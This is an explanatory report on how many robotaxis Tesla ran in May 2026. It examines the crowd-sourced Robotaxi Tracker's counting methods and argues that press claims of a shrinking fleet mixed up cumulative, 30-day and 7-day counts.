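# How many robotaxis did Tesla have in May 2026? The independent tracker counts and their reliability

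## What was Tesla's robotaxi service in May 2026, and why did outsiders count its cars?

Tesla's robotaxi service is a ride-hailing business that carries paying passengers in Tesla's own cars, using its own self-driving software. Riders order a Model Y SUV through the Robotaxi app. In May 2026 the service operated in three Texas cities, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and around San Francisco. In the Texas cities, Tesla ran cars with no employee on board, though many cars in Austin still had one. Around San Francisco, every car had an employee behind the wheel. Tesla did not publish the size of its fleet, so outsiders who wanted to know it had to count the cars themselves.

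### From Austin to Dallas and Houston

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin on 22 June 2025, at a flat fare of $4.20. *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee* (Condon, 2025) describes a small trial in which ten or twelve cars picked up passengers inside a limited zone. A Tesla employee sat in the front passenger seat in case of trouble, and other staff monitored the cars remotely.

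Less than six weeks later, on 31 July, Tesla started a second service in the San Francisco Bay Area. Riders used the same app, at first by invitation only, but a driver sat behind the wheel and used the self-driving software, as Fuentes reported in *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Bay Area with drivers* (2025). Days earlier, the state had told Tesla it lacked the permits to charge for autonomous rides. Tesla's operating conditions there would require an employee at the wheel at all times, according to Insurance Journal's *No Mention of Robotaxi as Tesla Launches Ride-Hailing in San Francisco* (2025), whereas the Austin employee sat on the passenger side.

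On 22 January 2026 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced the first Austin rides with no safety monitor in the car. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, wrote that "a few" cars would run this way at first and that their share would rise over time (Claims Journal, 2026). *Elon Musk Promised 1,000 Texas Robotaxis Last Year. It's Nowhere Near That* (Dnistran, 2026) reports one such car on the first day and eight a month later, using figures from Robotaxi Tracker, a crowd-sourced website that logs number plates and rides. Videos soon showed black Teslas with safety monitors inside following the cars without monitors, and Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* concluded that Tesla had merely moved the monitors to a different vehicle.

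Tesla launched the service in Dallas and Houston on 18 April 2026. Business Recorder's *Tesla expands robotaxi service to Dallas, Houston* (2026) noted that Tesla's launch videos showed cars with nobody in the front seats, and that the company posted maps of both service areas but no fleet size. Both services started small. Three days after the launch, Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) reported two cars for roughly 24 square miles of Houston's north-western suburbs. By then, Austin had more than 40 cars in a 244-square-mile zone, but only about a dozen of them ran without a monitor.

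| Place | Start of the service | Tesla employee in the car, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 22 June 2025 | In some cars; the first rides without one took place on 22 January 2026 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 31 July 2025 | Always, behind the wheel |
| Dallas | 18 April 2026 | None at launch |
| Houston | 18 April 2026 | None at launch |

### Supervised and unsupervised cars

For the May counts, an unsupervised car is a Tesla robotaxi carrying passengers with no Tesla employee on board. Staff in Austin and Palo Alto can still assist such a car remotely and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 miles an hour, according to a letter from Tesla that TechSpot reported. A car with a Tesla vehicle trailing it also counts, although Electrek would not have called it unsupervised in January.

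A supervised car has an employee on board. In Texas the employee is a safety monitor, who watches while the software drives. In California the employee is legally the driver. Tesla wrote to California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing, that its Bay Area passengers travel with "Level 2" driver assistance, which means the software steers, accelerates and brakes, but a human has to watch the road throughout and remains responsible for the driving. In November 2025 Casey Blaine, the company's senior regulatory counsel, told the commission by email that the Californian software, unlike the version in Texas, needs "the presence and monitoring of a human driver". Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) quotes the email, which Bloomberg obtained through a public records request.

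The Bay Area service is closer to a chauffeur business with good driver assistance than to a driverless taxi, and Tesla runs it under a California permit for chartered passenger transport. The branding obscures this, because Tesla uses the same app in the Bay Area and Texas, and its quarterly report to shareholders, *Q1 2026 Update* (2026), lists the Bay Area with the Texas cities in one "Robotaxi Coverage" table. Only the status column separates them, with "Safety Driver" for the Bay Area and "Ramping Unsupervised" for Austin, Dallas and Houston.

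The size of "Tesla's robotaxi fleet" depends on which cars are included. Counting only unsupervised cars gives the smallest figure. By Axios' numbers, adding the monitored cars in Austin more than tripled that city's total in April, and adding the Bay Area changes the total again. Riders in Austin also couldn't always tell in advance which kind of car would come. In January, enthusiast David Moss went through 58 robotaxis before getting an unsupervised one. A Bloomberg reporter who tested the service there in the weeks before 11 June found a monitor in the front seat on three rides out of ten.

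### Why the number mattered

Much of Tesla's stock-market value, about $1.3 trillion in April 2026, rested on the expectation that the company would succeed in AI and robotics as well as in selling cars, according to Business Recorder. The robotaxi service was the most concrete of these newer businesses because it already had paying customers, but Tesla's financial results included little information about it. In January the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that revenue and cost per mile were "not meaningful to discuss at the moment", as Mathews reported in *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The number of cars was therefore one of the few things outsiders could hope to measure.

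The count was also relevant to how far Tesla trusted its own software. On the April 2026 earnings call, which Alvarez (2026) published as *FULL TRANSCRIPT*, Musk named "rigorous validation" as the limiting factor for expansion. He argued that it made no sense to deploy at large scale while software improvements that would make the cars safer were on the way. Later in the call he put more emphasis on cars that become overcautious and get stuck, for example at railway crossings. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies autonomous vehicles, interpreted the same facts more critically, telling Bloomberg that Tesla "is clearly not confident in the reliability of their technologies". A small fleet is consistent with both explanations, but a fleet of many hundreds of unsupervised cars would have been hard to reconcile with Smith's.

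Musk's forecasts also gave people something to compare the count with. In 2019 he told investors to expect more than a million robotaxis on the road within a year, according to Carscoops' *In 2020, Tesla Was Supposed To Have 1 Million Robotaxis* (2026). The forecasts relevant here begin just before the Austin launch.

In May 2025 Musk told CNBC that Tesla would start with "probably 10 for a week", go to 20, 30 and 40, and "probably be at 1,000 within a few months", as quoted by InsideEVs. In July he said autonomous rides would probably reach about half the US population by the end of the year. On the All-In podcast of 31 October 2025, he lowered his forecast for Austin to "500 or more" cars by year-end and predicted 1,000 or more in the Bay Area, according to Electrek (2025). A few weeks later he wrote that the Austin fleet "should roughly double next month".

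CleanTechnica's *Tesla Appears to Have 29 Robotaxis in Operation in Austin* (2025) pointed out that Tesla had never told the public how many cars it had, so nobody could check whether the fleet doubled. A reader had referred the outlet to Robotaxi Tracker, which listed 29 cars in Austin and 106 in the Bay Area. Doubling the Austin fleet would bring it to 58 cars, against Musk's target of 500. Deutsche Bank also had high expectations, suggesting 1,500 cars across the two areas before 2026. In Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ unsupervised fleet finally shows some signs of ramping up*, Fred Lambert, the site's editor and a frequent critic of the programme, recalled that he had expected about 100 unsupervised cars by the end of 2025 and had considered that pessimistic.

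Musk gave the nearest thing to a company figure on the earnings call of 28 January 2026. An investor had put the fleet at about 200 vehicles "based on public tracking". Musk answered that the cars carrying paid customers were "well over 500 at this point between the Bay Area and Austin" and that the number would probably double every month, as quoted in Electrek's *Musk says Tesla could have 2 million robotaxis in a year* (2026). His figure is hard to use because he did not separate cars with a driver from those without one. He also gave no period, so it might include every car that had ever carried a paying passenger. The growth rate is easier to test, since 500 cars doubling monthly from late January would become 8,000 by late May.

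That would have been about twice the size of the fleet run by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and the one Tesla is usually compared with. Waymo's fleet size in May 2026 is on record because the company recalled its driving system after an empty car drove into an impassable stretch of flooded road on 20 April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the federal road-safety regulator on 6 May, covers 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owns all of them, and the recall covers the system fitted to its vehicles "capable of driverless operation". The Next Web (2026) therefore treated the figure as the size of Waymo's US fleet, nearly 90% more than the roughly 2,000 vehicles the company had confirmed in September 2025.

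Some of Waymo's 3,791 vehicles capable of driverless operation were presumably in depots or on test rather than carrying passengers. Electrek's late-April article gave a lower figure of about 3,000 robotaxis in 10 cities, completing more than 500,000 paid trips a week. Even using that figure and the 39 unsupervised Teslas that CleanTechnica reported in mid-May, one of the higher counts in that month's press, Waymo had more than 75 cars for each of Tesla's.

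### One website behind the press counts

Tesla did not give the size of its robotaxi fleet when it reported its first-quarter results in April. It told shareholders that paid robotaxi miles had nearly doubled from the previous quarter, and it charted the running total. Mileage doesn't reveal the fleet size, because a few busy cars can cover the same distance as many lightly used ones. Under the terms of Musk's 2025 pay award, Tesla also includes unsupervised robotaxis in its all-time total of vehicle deliveries, but the report rounded that total to the nearest hundred thousand, at 9.2 million, which is too coarse to show a few dozen cars. On the earnings call, Taneja said that the robotaxi fleet had grown during the quarter but again gave no number.

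Axios asked Tesla about its Houston operation and got no reply. Its article used Robotaxi Tracker's data for the number of cars in Houston and the outlines of the service areas. The site's founder is Ethan McKanna, an engineering student at Texas A&M University. In *The Number of Robotaxis Tesla Is Actually Running Will Make You Snort*, Landymore described him as filling the gap left by a "tight-lipped" Tesla. An official number, covering only Texas, did not appear until 28 May 2026, when new Texas rules made Tesla's vehicle registrations public, as Bloomberg reported in *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026).

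So for nearly all of May, journalists took their figures from McKanna's site, Robotaxi Tracker, either directly or second-hand. Dallas Express' *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Gains Ground In Dallas As Texas Driverless Race Grows* (2026) used it on 3 May. CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Unsupervised Robotaxi Count IS Growing* (2026) did so on 13 May, prompted by Ole Laursen, the reader who had told the outlet about the site in December. The most quoted numbers of the month, 20 unsupervised cars and 34 active cars in all, 9 of them in the Bay Area, come from Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ fleet is actually shrinking, not growing, new data shows* (2026), which was published on 26 May and also relied on the tracker. Carscoops then drew on both the site and Electrek. Dnistran had the official Texas figure on 29 May but still used the tracker to divide the cars among Austin, Dallas and Houston, since the state does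 not list them by city.

These articles don't all give the same number, partly because McKanna's site offers several kinds of count. Articles that do agree don't independently confirm each other, since they would all have repeated any mistake on the site.

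## How does Robotaxi Tracker turn a sighting into a count?

Robotaxi Tracker is a database of number plates. Members of the public photograph cars and report their rides, administrators check the submissions, and the site counts the plates. Every count omits cars that nobody has reported, and the cumulative count can still include cars that Tesla retired long ago.

### Who built the site, and when

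By the time Ethan McKanna spoke to Electrek about the site on 22 December 2025, he had found 32 different Tesla Model Ys in the Austin service, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s Robotaxi project in Austin is much smaller than Musk claims* (2025). He had also worked out how to request waiting times from Tesla's app automatically, which gives a separate way of estimating how many cars are on the road.

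Robotaxi Tracker's launch date is uncertain. Its list of plates was public by 1 December 2025, when CleanTechnica passed on a reader's impression that it "seems to be based on people documenting license plates". The site's first news post, McKanna's *Welcome to Robotaxi Tracker News* (2024), is dated 6 December 2024, but the year is probably a slip for 2025, because Tesla's service began more than six months after that date. The site's *Privacy Policy* (2024), dated 10 December 2024, probably has the same error. The iPhone app came out on 9 January 2026, according to App Pricing Lab's *Robotaxi Tracker* (2026).

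McKanna had no announced connection with Tesla when journalists began using his figures, but he interned with its Robotaxi team in the summer of 2026, as The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* disclosed.

### From a photograph to a database entry

McKanna explains the process in the 11 April 2026 version of Robotaxi Tracker's *Methodology*. To add a new car, a contributor signs in, enters the number plate and uploads one to three photos. For a Tesla, the contributor also gives the paint and interior colours. The form asks for the service area and has room for notes. The site checks that the plate fits the format it expects for that operator.

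The entry then waits in a queue for an administrator, who checks the plate, judges whether the photos are authentic, looks for an existing entry for the same car and confirms the service area. Once an administrator approves the entry, the car goes into the database with a "first spotted" date.

These checks should keep out jokes and most double entries, but the tracker still misses any car that nobody photographs. In Houston in April, for example, someone willing to submit a photo had to come across one of the few cars in service. McKanna warns at the top of the page that the figures "may significantly undercount the actual fleet size".

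The site could also overcount. It identifies each car by its plate, so if Tesla put new plates on an old car, that car could enter the database twice. A misread character could also add a car that doesn't exist, unless the administrator noticed that the photo showed a different plate. To protect contributors' privacy, administrators delete the photos after approving an entry, so nobody can later check a doubtful car against them.

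### Keeping a car up to date

Once a car is in the database, its "last spotted" date shows when somebody most recently reported it. Contributors can update this date by logging a ride or by submitting a "spotting", which requires a new photo and the date of the sighting.

To log a ride, a passenger picks the car's plate from the list of known cars, enters the distance and service area, and uploads at least one screenshot or photo. A passenger whose car isn't on the list therefore has to submit it first. An administrator then checks that the distance is reasonable, the date is not in the future, and the picture supports the claim.

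The date of the ride is optional, and the site fills in the current date if the passenger leaves it blank. If someone logs last Monday's ride this Monday without a date, the car looks active a week later than it was. This hardly affects a total covering many months, but it can keep a parked car in the 7-day count for an extra week.

A plain sighting also updates the "last spotted" date, and a passer-by can photograph a car that is charging, parked or driving around empty. The claim in EVXL's *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Filings Reveal Just 42 Texas Vehicles* (2026) that the tracker measures "cars that actually moved riders" is therefore too strong. McKanna could be using only logged rides for his active counts, but the methodology page contains no such rule, and Electrek described the cars in the 7-day count as "seen in the last seven days".

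Reports also take time to reach the counts because an administrator has to approve them. An approved report can change a car's first or last sighting date, so the site's figure for a past date may rise after a journalist has quoted it.

### Who sends in the reports

McKanna encourages contributors with badges and public rankings. According to Robotaxi Tracker's App Store page, contributors compete on vehicles discovered, trips logged and miles contributed. A new photo of a car already in the database doesn't raise a contributor's position in any of these rankings. Contributors who want to rank higher therefore have much more reason to take many rides and look for unknown plates, which helps the cumulative count, than to photograph known cars every week.

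The 7-day count therefore probably depends mostly on rides, and a few keen passengers could account for a large share of those. If one of them went on holiday, several cars might drop out of the count while still carrying other people.

Frequent riding doesn't guarantee a good sample of the fleet either. McKanna told Electrek in December that he was "consistently getting the same vehicle multiple times" in Austin, which he took as a sign that few cars were out at once. Because Tesla's app tends to send whichever car is nearby, five rides by one person may update the date of only one car.

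### Automatic ride logging

By 2 May 2026, Robotaxi Tracker's home page was advertising an iPhone app feature called "Auto-Sync Rides", with the promise that "every trip sharpens the community's fleet data". The name suggests that the app collects a passenger's rides without manual entry.

The methodology page is three weeks older and describes only rides that passengers enter by hand. It doesn't explain where the app would get the ride data, how often it would update them or whether an administrator would still review each ride. These gaps are fairly important for the May figures because an unknown share of the rides used may have been added automatically.

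If the feature works as its name suggests, it should improve the count by automatically logging the routine trips that passengers tend to forget to log, presumably with the right date. But it only helps with passengers who have installed the app, which runs on Apple devices. Other passengers have to report their rides through the website, or the rides go unrecorded.

Automatic logging could also make the count rise or fall for reasons unrelated to Tesla. The update notes on Robotaxi Tracker's May App Store page mention "sync fixes" but don't explain what had gone wrong. If ride syncing failed for a week, the 7-day count could fall even if Tesla had every car on the road. There is no evidence that this happened in late May.

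### Rider cars, test cars and inactive cars

The main figure on the site's home page is the number of "Rider Vehicles", which give rides to the public. A line below it gives the total including test cars. Tesla uses these for development and validation, and passengers can't order them.

Test cars include prototypes of the Cybercab, a Tesla robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and ordinary-looking cars that drive without a safety driver before Tesla opens them to the public. According to Robotaxi Tracker, administrators identify test cars by visible signs (such as the words "TEST VEHICLE" or the Cybercab's body shape), plates they already know from the test fleet, or information from sources they consider reliable.

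A Cybercab is easy to recognise, but an empty Model Y is harder to classify because a photo from the pavement doesn't show whether it is on a test drive or on its way to a passenger. A screenshot of a paid ride would confirm that the car carries passengers. Without one, an administrator can list a working robotaxi as a test car, which makes the rider count too low, or a test car as a robotaxi, which makes it too high.

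The total depends heavily on which categories are counted. On 13 May CleanTechnica found 48 cars listed as serving passengers in Austin, along with 56 inactive cars and 38 Cybercabs in a test fleet. If the three groups don't overlap, they add up to 142 cars, almost three times as many as the first group alone.

The 56 inactive cars outnumber the 48 rider cars, so the site was evidently leaving at least some inactive cars out of its main number by mid-May. The methodology page has no category for inactive cars and no rule for when a car becomes inactive. A month without a report would be a natural cut-off, because McKanna uses that period elsewhere on the page.

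### The cumulative, 30-day and 7-day counts

News reports in April and May 2026 used three kinds of count from the site:

- The **cumulative count** is the number of cars ever verified in a category, including those no longer in use.
- The **30-day active count** is the number of different cars that the tracker recorded in the last thirty days.
- The **7-day active count** is the number of different cars that the tracker recorded in the last seven days.

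Each car counts once, whether one person reported it or twenty people did. For the same category of car on the same date, the counts must satisfy

7-day active count ≤ 30-day active count ≤ cumulative count.

The methodology page defines only one of the three counts, the cumulative one. McKanna's growth chart for Tesla adds each car on its "first spotted" date, which he describes as approximate for some early discoveries. For Waymo, the chart uses fleet sizes that the company or major news outlets have published. The Tesla curve depends on sightings and can miss cars that nobody reported, so the chart is a poor basis for a precise comparison of the two companies.

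The meaning of the active counts has to be inferred from how the site and journalists present them. McKanna's estimate of the fleet's mileage in Austin comes closest to a published rule. He treats a car as active from its "first spotted" date until 30 days after its "last spotted" date, and uses the daily number of active cars to spread Tesla's officially reported miles over the calendar. He smooths that number to reduce the effect of any one unusual day, giving the new day's figure a weight of 25% and the previous smoothed value 75%.

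Electrek's article from late April used all three counts, and its figures do not conflict. It gave a cumulative count of 25 unsupervised cars, a 7-day count of about 17, and a 30-day count of 165, which covered supervised and unsupervised cars in all of Tesla's locations.

The cumulative count can't show a fleet shrinking because, apart from corrections such as the removal of a duplicate, it never falls. The active counts fall when Tesla takes cars off the road, but they also fall when contributors lose interest and report fewer sightings.

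Comparing a cumulative count with a 7-day count can therefore suggest a change that never happened. In late April, the cumulative count was 25 unsupervised cars and the 7-day count was 17, so a reader who switched from the first to the second would have seen a false drop of eight cars. The mistake is harder to notice when the cumulative count is older than the 7-day count.

### How does a car become "unsupervised"?

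Robotaxi Tracker's App Store page shows that a February 2026 update to the phone app gave unsupervised passenger cars a badge and added a count of them to the home screen. The "unsupervised" label therefore applies to cars as well as to rides.

McKanna had documented how a car gets into the database, but not how it gets this label, which defines the category that most May headlines were about. The methodology page lists the information that the site keeps on each car, including plate, dates, colours, service area, operator and number of trips. The list doesn't include whether an employee is on board, and the published description of the submission form doesn't mention a question about this.

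The site also sorts individual rides by whether they were supervised. A post in the Motley Fool forum thread *Autonomous vehicle predictions 2026* used the site's data to count about 400 unsupervised rides. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* reported in August that all 170 Austin rides monitored over two weeks had been unsupervised. A reasonable guess is that passengers indicate whether anyone was in the front of the car, and that the car gets its badge after its first ride without an employee.

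Even if that guess is right, it doesn't settle how the site counts a car that changes status. If one unsupervised ride earns a permanent badge, the site will keep counting the car as unsupervised after Tesla puts a monitor back in it, and the unsupervised count will be too high. If Tesla instead removes the monitor from a car listed as supervised, the count will be too low until somebody reports the change and an administrator updates the entry. This second kind of change did happen later in the year, when McKanna said that cars whose plates were previously marked as supervised were giving unsupervised rides, according to The Next Web.

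In May this was mainly a problem in Austin, which had both supervised and unsupervised cars. Elsewhere a car's location was usually enough to classify it correctly, but most of the unsupervised cars were in Austin.

### An invented car over six weeks

In a hypothetical case, Tesla puts a Model Y into service in Austin on 6 April 2026. A passer-by photographs it that day, and an administrator approves the entry immediately. A passenger logs a ride on 9 April. On 10 April Tesla parks the car in a depot for nearly five weeks. It returns to service on 14 May, and another passenger logs a ride that day.

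The table shows when each count would include the car, up to 17 May. It treats the day of a report as the first of the seven or thirty days.

| Dates | What the car is doing | Cumulative count | 30-day active count | 7-day active count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–9 April | Carrying passengers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10–15 April | Parked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 16 April–8 May | Parked | Yes | Yes | No |
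| 9–13 May | Parked | Yes | No | No |
| 14–17 May | Carrying passengers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The car is in service on 8 of the 42 days. The 7-day count includes it on 14 days, the 30-day count on 37 and the cumulative count on all 42. All three counts overstate this car's activity, the 7-day count by the least. If Tesla had scrapped the car on 10 April, the cumulative count would still have included it in May.

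A photo can increase the overstatement. If someone photographs the car through the depot fence on 20 April and an administrator approves the spotting, the car goes back into the 7-day count until 26 April even though it hasn't moved, assuming the count uses the "last spotted" date.

The car's label may also make a count wrong. If a monitor sat in the car in April and Tesla removed the monitor before 14 May, the unsupervised count for 14 May is one car short until an administrator updates the label. The label doesn't affect the total for Tesla's active cars.

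Suppose instead that Tesla never parks the car. It carries passengers every day from 6 April to 17 May, but only the passengers of 9 April and 14 May log their rides, and nobody photographs it in between. The entries on the site and every "Yes" and "No" in the table stay the same, so the 7-day count leaves out a working robotaxi on 28 of the 42 days.

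## How many Tesla robotaxis did the tracker show in May 2026?

In late May 2026, Robotaxi Tracker showed 34 Teslas active in the previous seven days, 20 of them unsupervised. Over the previous thirty days, it showed 92 active Teslas, 33 of them unsupervised. The cumulative count of unsupervised cars had reached 39 by mid-May.

### The published figures

Most of the figures come from news sites that took them directly from Robotaxi Tracker. A few come from BASENOR, a seller of Tesla accessories whose blog relays posts by Tesla enthusiasts on X. BASENOR's *Tesla's Unsupervised Robotaxi Fleet Grows 2.4x in One Month* (2026) has the counts for late April, and its *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Hits 29 Units Across Texas* (2026) has those for the first week of May. The blog is a weak source on its own, but its numbers fit the ones that news sites published just before and after.

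| Type of count | Date | Cars | Location | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative, unsupervised | 25 April | 19 | Texas | BASENOR |
| | Late April | 25 | Austin 19, Dallas 3, Houston 3 | Electrek |
| | 3 May | 32 | Austin 21, Dallas 5, Houston 6 | Dallas Express |
| | 4 May | 36 | Austin 25, Dallas 5, Houston 6 | BASENOR |
| | 7 May | 38 | Austin 27, Dallas 5, Houston 6 | BASENOR |
| | 13 May | 39 | Austin 27, Dallas 5, Houston 6 (sum: 38) | CleanTechnica |
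| 7-day active, unsupervised | Late April | about 17 | Texas | Electrek |
| | 26 May | 20 | Austin 14, Dallas 3, Houston 3 | Electrek |
| 7-day active, all cars | 26 May | 34 | Texas 25, Bay Area 9 | Electrek |
| 30-day active, unsupervised | Late May | 33 | Texas | Carscoops |
| 30-day active, all cars | Late April | 165 | Texas 58, Bay Area 107 | Electrek |
| | Late May | 92 | Texas 40, Bay Area 52 | Carscoops |

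The Texas figures in the "all cars" rows are the total minus the Bay Area.

The city figures for 13 May add up to 38, but CleanTechnica gave a total of 39. The missing car was probably in Austin. Ole Laursen, the reader who prompted the article, put Austin at "something like 28", which would bring the total to 39. The forum thread *Autonomous vehicle predictions 2026* also shows the city's all-time count levelling off at about 28 plates.

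The cumulative count rose from 25 on 30 April to 38 on 7 May, with seven cars added on 3 May alone, but only one more was added by 13 May. According to BASENOR, the four Austin cars added on 4 May had previously carried passengers with a monitor on board, so the unsupervised count can grow without Tesla putting more cars on the road.

On 3 May Dallas Express found that the site also had a much larger total of 663 tracked Tesla vehicles "across all categories", presumably including test cars and cars no longer in use. A later version of that total may be the source of a claim by Whole Mars Catalog, a pro-Tesla account on X, that the robotaxi fleet had 700 vehicles. BASENOR's *Tesla's Unsupervised Robotaxi Fleet Is Shrinking* (2026) added the claim on 29 May as a correction to the figure of 20. But the 700 vehicles were not all giving rides, and only 92 had any recorded activity in the previous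 thirty days.

### Where the 34 and the 165 cars were

Of the 34 cars the tracker showed on 26 May, 25 were in Texas and nine were in the Bay Area, though people sometimes quote all 34 as Tesla's Texas fleet. Twenty of the Texas cars were unsupervised and five had a safety monitor. If all five were in Austin, about a quarter of the city's 19 active cars had a monitor. The Bloomberg reporter found a monitor on a similar share of rides, three out of ten, but that is a very small sample.

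BASENOR misread the same figure differently, describing 34 vehicles "with only 20 actively operating". All 34 were active, and 20 of them had no employee on board.

The 165 cars counted in late April covered all of Tesla's locations, and 107 of them were in the Bay Area. Treating 165 as the Californian figure and comparing it with the later 9 would greatly exaggerate the decline there. *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后* (刘, 2026), an article in China's National Business Daily, may reflect a similar confusion. It reported that Tesla had withdrawn 158 supervised cars from the Bay Area, 51 more than the tracker had recorded there in the thirty days to late April. It also placed all of Tesla's roughly 20 unsupervised cars in Austin, but on 26 May six of the 20 were in Dallas and Houston.

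### Was the fleet shrinking?

In late April, Fred Lambert wrote in Electrek that the unsupervised fleet was showing its first real signs of growth. On 26 May he took that back and reported that the fleet was shrinking. He based this largely on two comparisons, each of which compared two different types of count.

Lambert compared the cumulative count of 25 unsupervised cars in late April with the 7-day count of 20 in late May. A fairer comparison uses the 7-day count from his April article, which was about 17 cars. By that measure, the number rose by about three.

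The switch also affected Electrek's figures for each city. The reported drop in Austin from 19 cars to 14 compares a cumulative count with a 7-day count. Lambert wrote that Dallas and Houston were stuck at the three cars each had launched with, but he reported in his April article that each had started with one. By mid-May the site listed five unsupervised cars in Dallas and six in Houston, and three in each city were active in the week to 26 May.

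For the whole service, Lambert compared a 30-day count of 165 cars with a 7-day count of 34, an apparent fall of 79%. Carscoops published a 30-day count of 92 for late May, so the fall between the two 30-day counts was 44%. Switching from the 30-day count of 92 to the 7-day count of 34 makes the fleet look 63% smaller, even though both describe it at almost the same time.

| Count | Late April | Late May | Change |
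|---|---|---|---|
| 7-day active, unsupervised | about 17 | 20 | about +3 |
| 30-day active, unsupervised | 17 to 25 (inferred) | 33 | +8 to +16 |
| 30-day active, Texas | 58 | 40 | −18 |
| 30-day active, Bay Area | 107 | 52 | −55 |
| 30-day active, all cars | 165 | 92 | −73 |
| 7-day active, all cars | Not published | 34 | Unknown |

None of the April articles gave a 30-day count for unsupervised cars, but it must have been between the 7-day count of about 17 and the cumulative count of 25. It was 33 in late May, so it must have risen.

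The decline in the total therefore came from supervised cars. About three-quarters of the decline was in the Bay Area. In Texas, between 33 and 41 of the 58 cars active in the thirty days to late April were supervised, compared with 7 of the 40 in late May. Some of these cars stayed in service but moved into the unsupervised category because they no longer carried a monitor.

Tesla's ride-hailing fleet as a whole had shrunk by the tracker's count, as Lambert said. He also published a 30-day chart, which he said peaked around December 2025 and January 2026 and had declined steadily since. But his figures don't show a fall in unsupervised cars between late April and late May. In April he had called those cars the part of the fleet "that actually matters" for Tesla's ambitions.

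The growth in unsupervised cars was weak, though. The cumulative count rose by 14 between late April and mid-May, while the 7-day count was about three higher by 26 May. In late April, about two-thirds of the unsupervised cars ever verified had been active in the previous week. A month later, about half had. Tesla may have been parking some cars or using them in rotation, or contributors may have been reporting fewer rides. A handful of extra reports could also explain a difference of three cars, so it is safer to call the 7-day count roughly flat than growing.

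Electrek also gave a chart of the unsupervised fleet as evidence of a decline, and Lambert said the fleet had peaked in late March or early April. That is hard to reconcile with the tracker's other numbers. According to BASENOR, the count of 19 on 25 April was 2.4 times the count a month earlier, which would have been about eight cars. The active count can't exceed the cumulative count, so any peak in late March or early April must have been below the 20 cars counted on 26 May.

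The site might instead have sorted cars in the chart by their current label. A car that carried passengers with a monitor in March and without one in May would then appear as unsupervised in both months, and the March figure would be too high. This is a guess, since the methodology page doesn't explain how the site draws that chart.

Tesla's supporters also overinterpreted these counts. Whole Mars Catalog extrapolated late April's 2.4-fold monthly growth to project 21,000 driverless Teslas by the end of 2026. It started from a cumulative count and assumed that a growth rate measured on fewer than 20 cars would continue for eight months.

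### Did the number fall during May?

Other outlets reported a steeper fall, from 39 cars in mid-May to 20 on 26 May. The mid-May numbers are cumulative and the later ones cover seven days, so the comparison doesn't show that any cars left the service. EVXL called the 39 a mid-May peak and wrote that the active count had then gone "backward". BASENOR's table listed drops from 27 to 14 in Austin, 5 to 3 in Dallas and 6 to 3 in Houston.

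The higher figures were still in use after 26 May. On 29 May, InsideEVs used the tracker to divide the official Texas figure of 42 into roughly 30 cars in Austin and six each in Dallas and Houston. That split is much closer to the cumulative count than to the 7-day count of 14, 3 and 3.

On 3 June, CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026) similarly compared the 20 unsupervised cars its editor found listed for Austin on the site with the 27 he had reported on 13 May, and concluded that the number had gone down. The 20 was probably a count of active cars, since the cumulative count for Austin was already 27 or 28. If it was a 7-day figure for Austin alone, the city had gained six active cars since 26 May, but it could also have been the total for all three cities.

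A 7-day count from mid-May would show whether the number fell within the month, but no outlet seems to have published one. The tracker recorded 33 different unsupervised cars in the thirty days to late May, so the 7-day count can't have been above 33 at any point in that period, unless late reports later raised it. The largest possible fall was therefore from 33 to 20, rather than from 39 to 20.

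A smaller fall is quite plausible. Thirteen cars joined the unsupervised list between 30 April and 7 May. If each got its label because of a ride that week, and 17 of the older cars also remained active, the 7-day count would have been about 30 in early May and then fallen by ten by 26 May. In that case, the number of active cars really did fall during May, though it ended the month slightly higher than in late April.

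This estimate depends on how quickly the site processed reports. If administrators approved a backlog of older rides in the first week of May, fewer of the 13 cars were active that week and the peak was lower. Even a real peak in the 7-day count might partly reflect contributors searching harder for new unsupervised cars while the list was growing by several cars a day.

### Why was the fleet so small?

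On the 22 April earnings call, Musk attributed the slow expansion to validation and to cars getting stuck. That was more than a month before Lambert reported that the fleet was shrinking. Musk wanted to expand without a single accident or injury. *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star, noted that several analysts found the expansion slower than expected.

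An investor asked why Tesla didn't put thousands of cars on the road to finish the validation sooner. Ashok Elluswamy answered that the company was enlarging its test fleet and collecting data from customers' cars. He added that Tesla also had to solve "scaling issues", such as robotaxis that block junctions or drop passengers off in slightly wrong places.

Musk described cars getting stuck as a convenience problem rather than a safety one. Alvarez's transcript includes two of his examples. In Austin, a dozen or more robotaxis queued in a left-turn lane behind a bus that a Waymo had hit, waiting for the bus to move. Other cars tried to turn into a road closed by construction, drove round the block and tried again, which Musk called "literal infinite looping".

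Musk wanted to finish version 15, a major rewrite of the software, before a very large rollout. He hoped it would be ready by the end of 2026 and was certain it would be by early 2027. This helps explain why Tesla didn't have thousands of robotaxis in May, but not why it would have taken any off the road. Elluswamy said expansion would continue on version 14.3 in the meantime, and the finance chief expected the fleet to keep growing.

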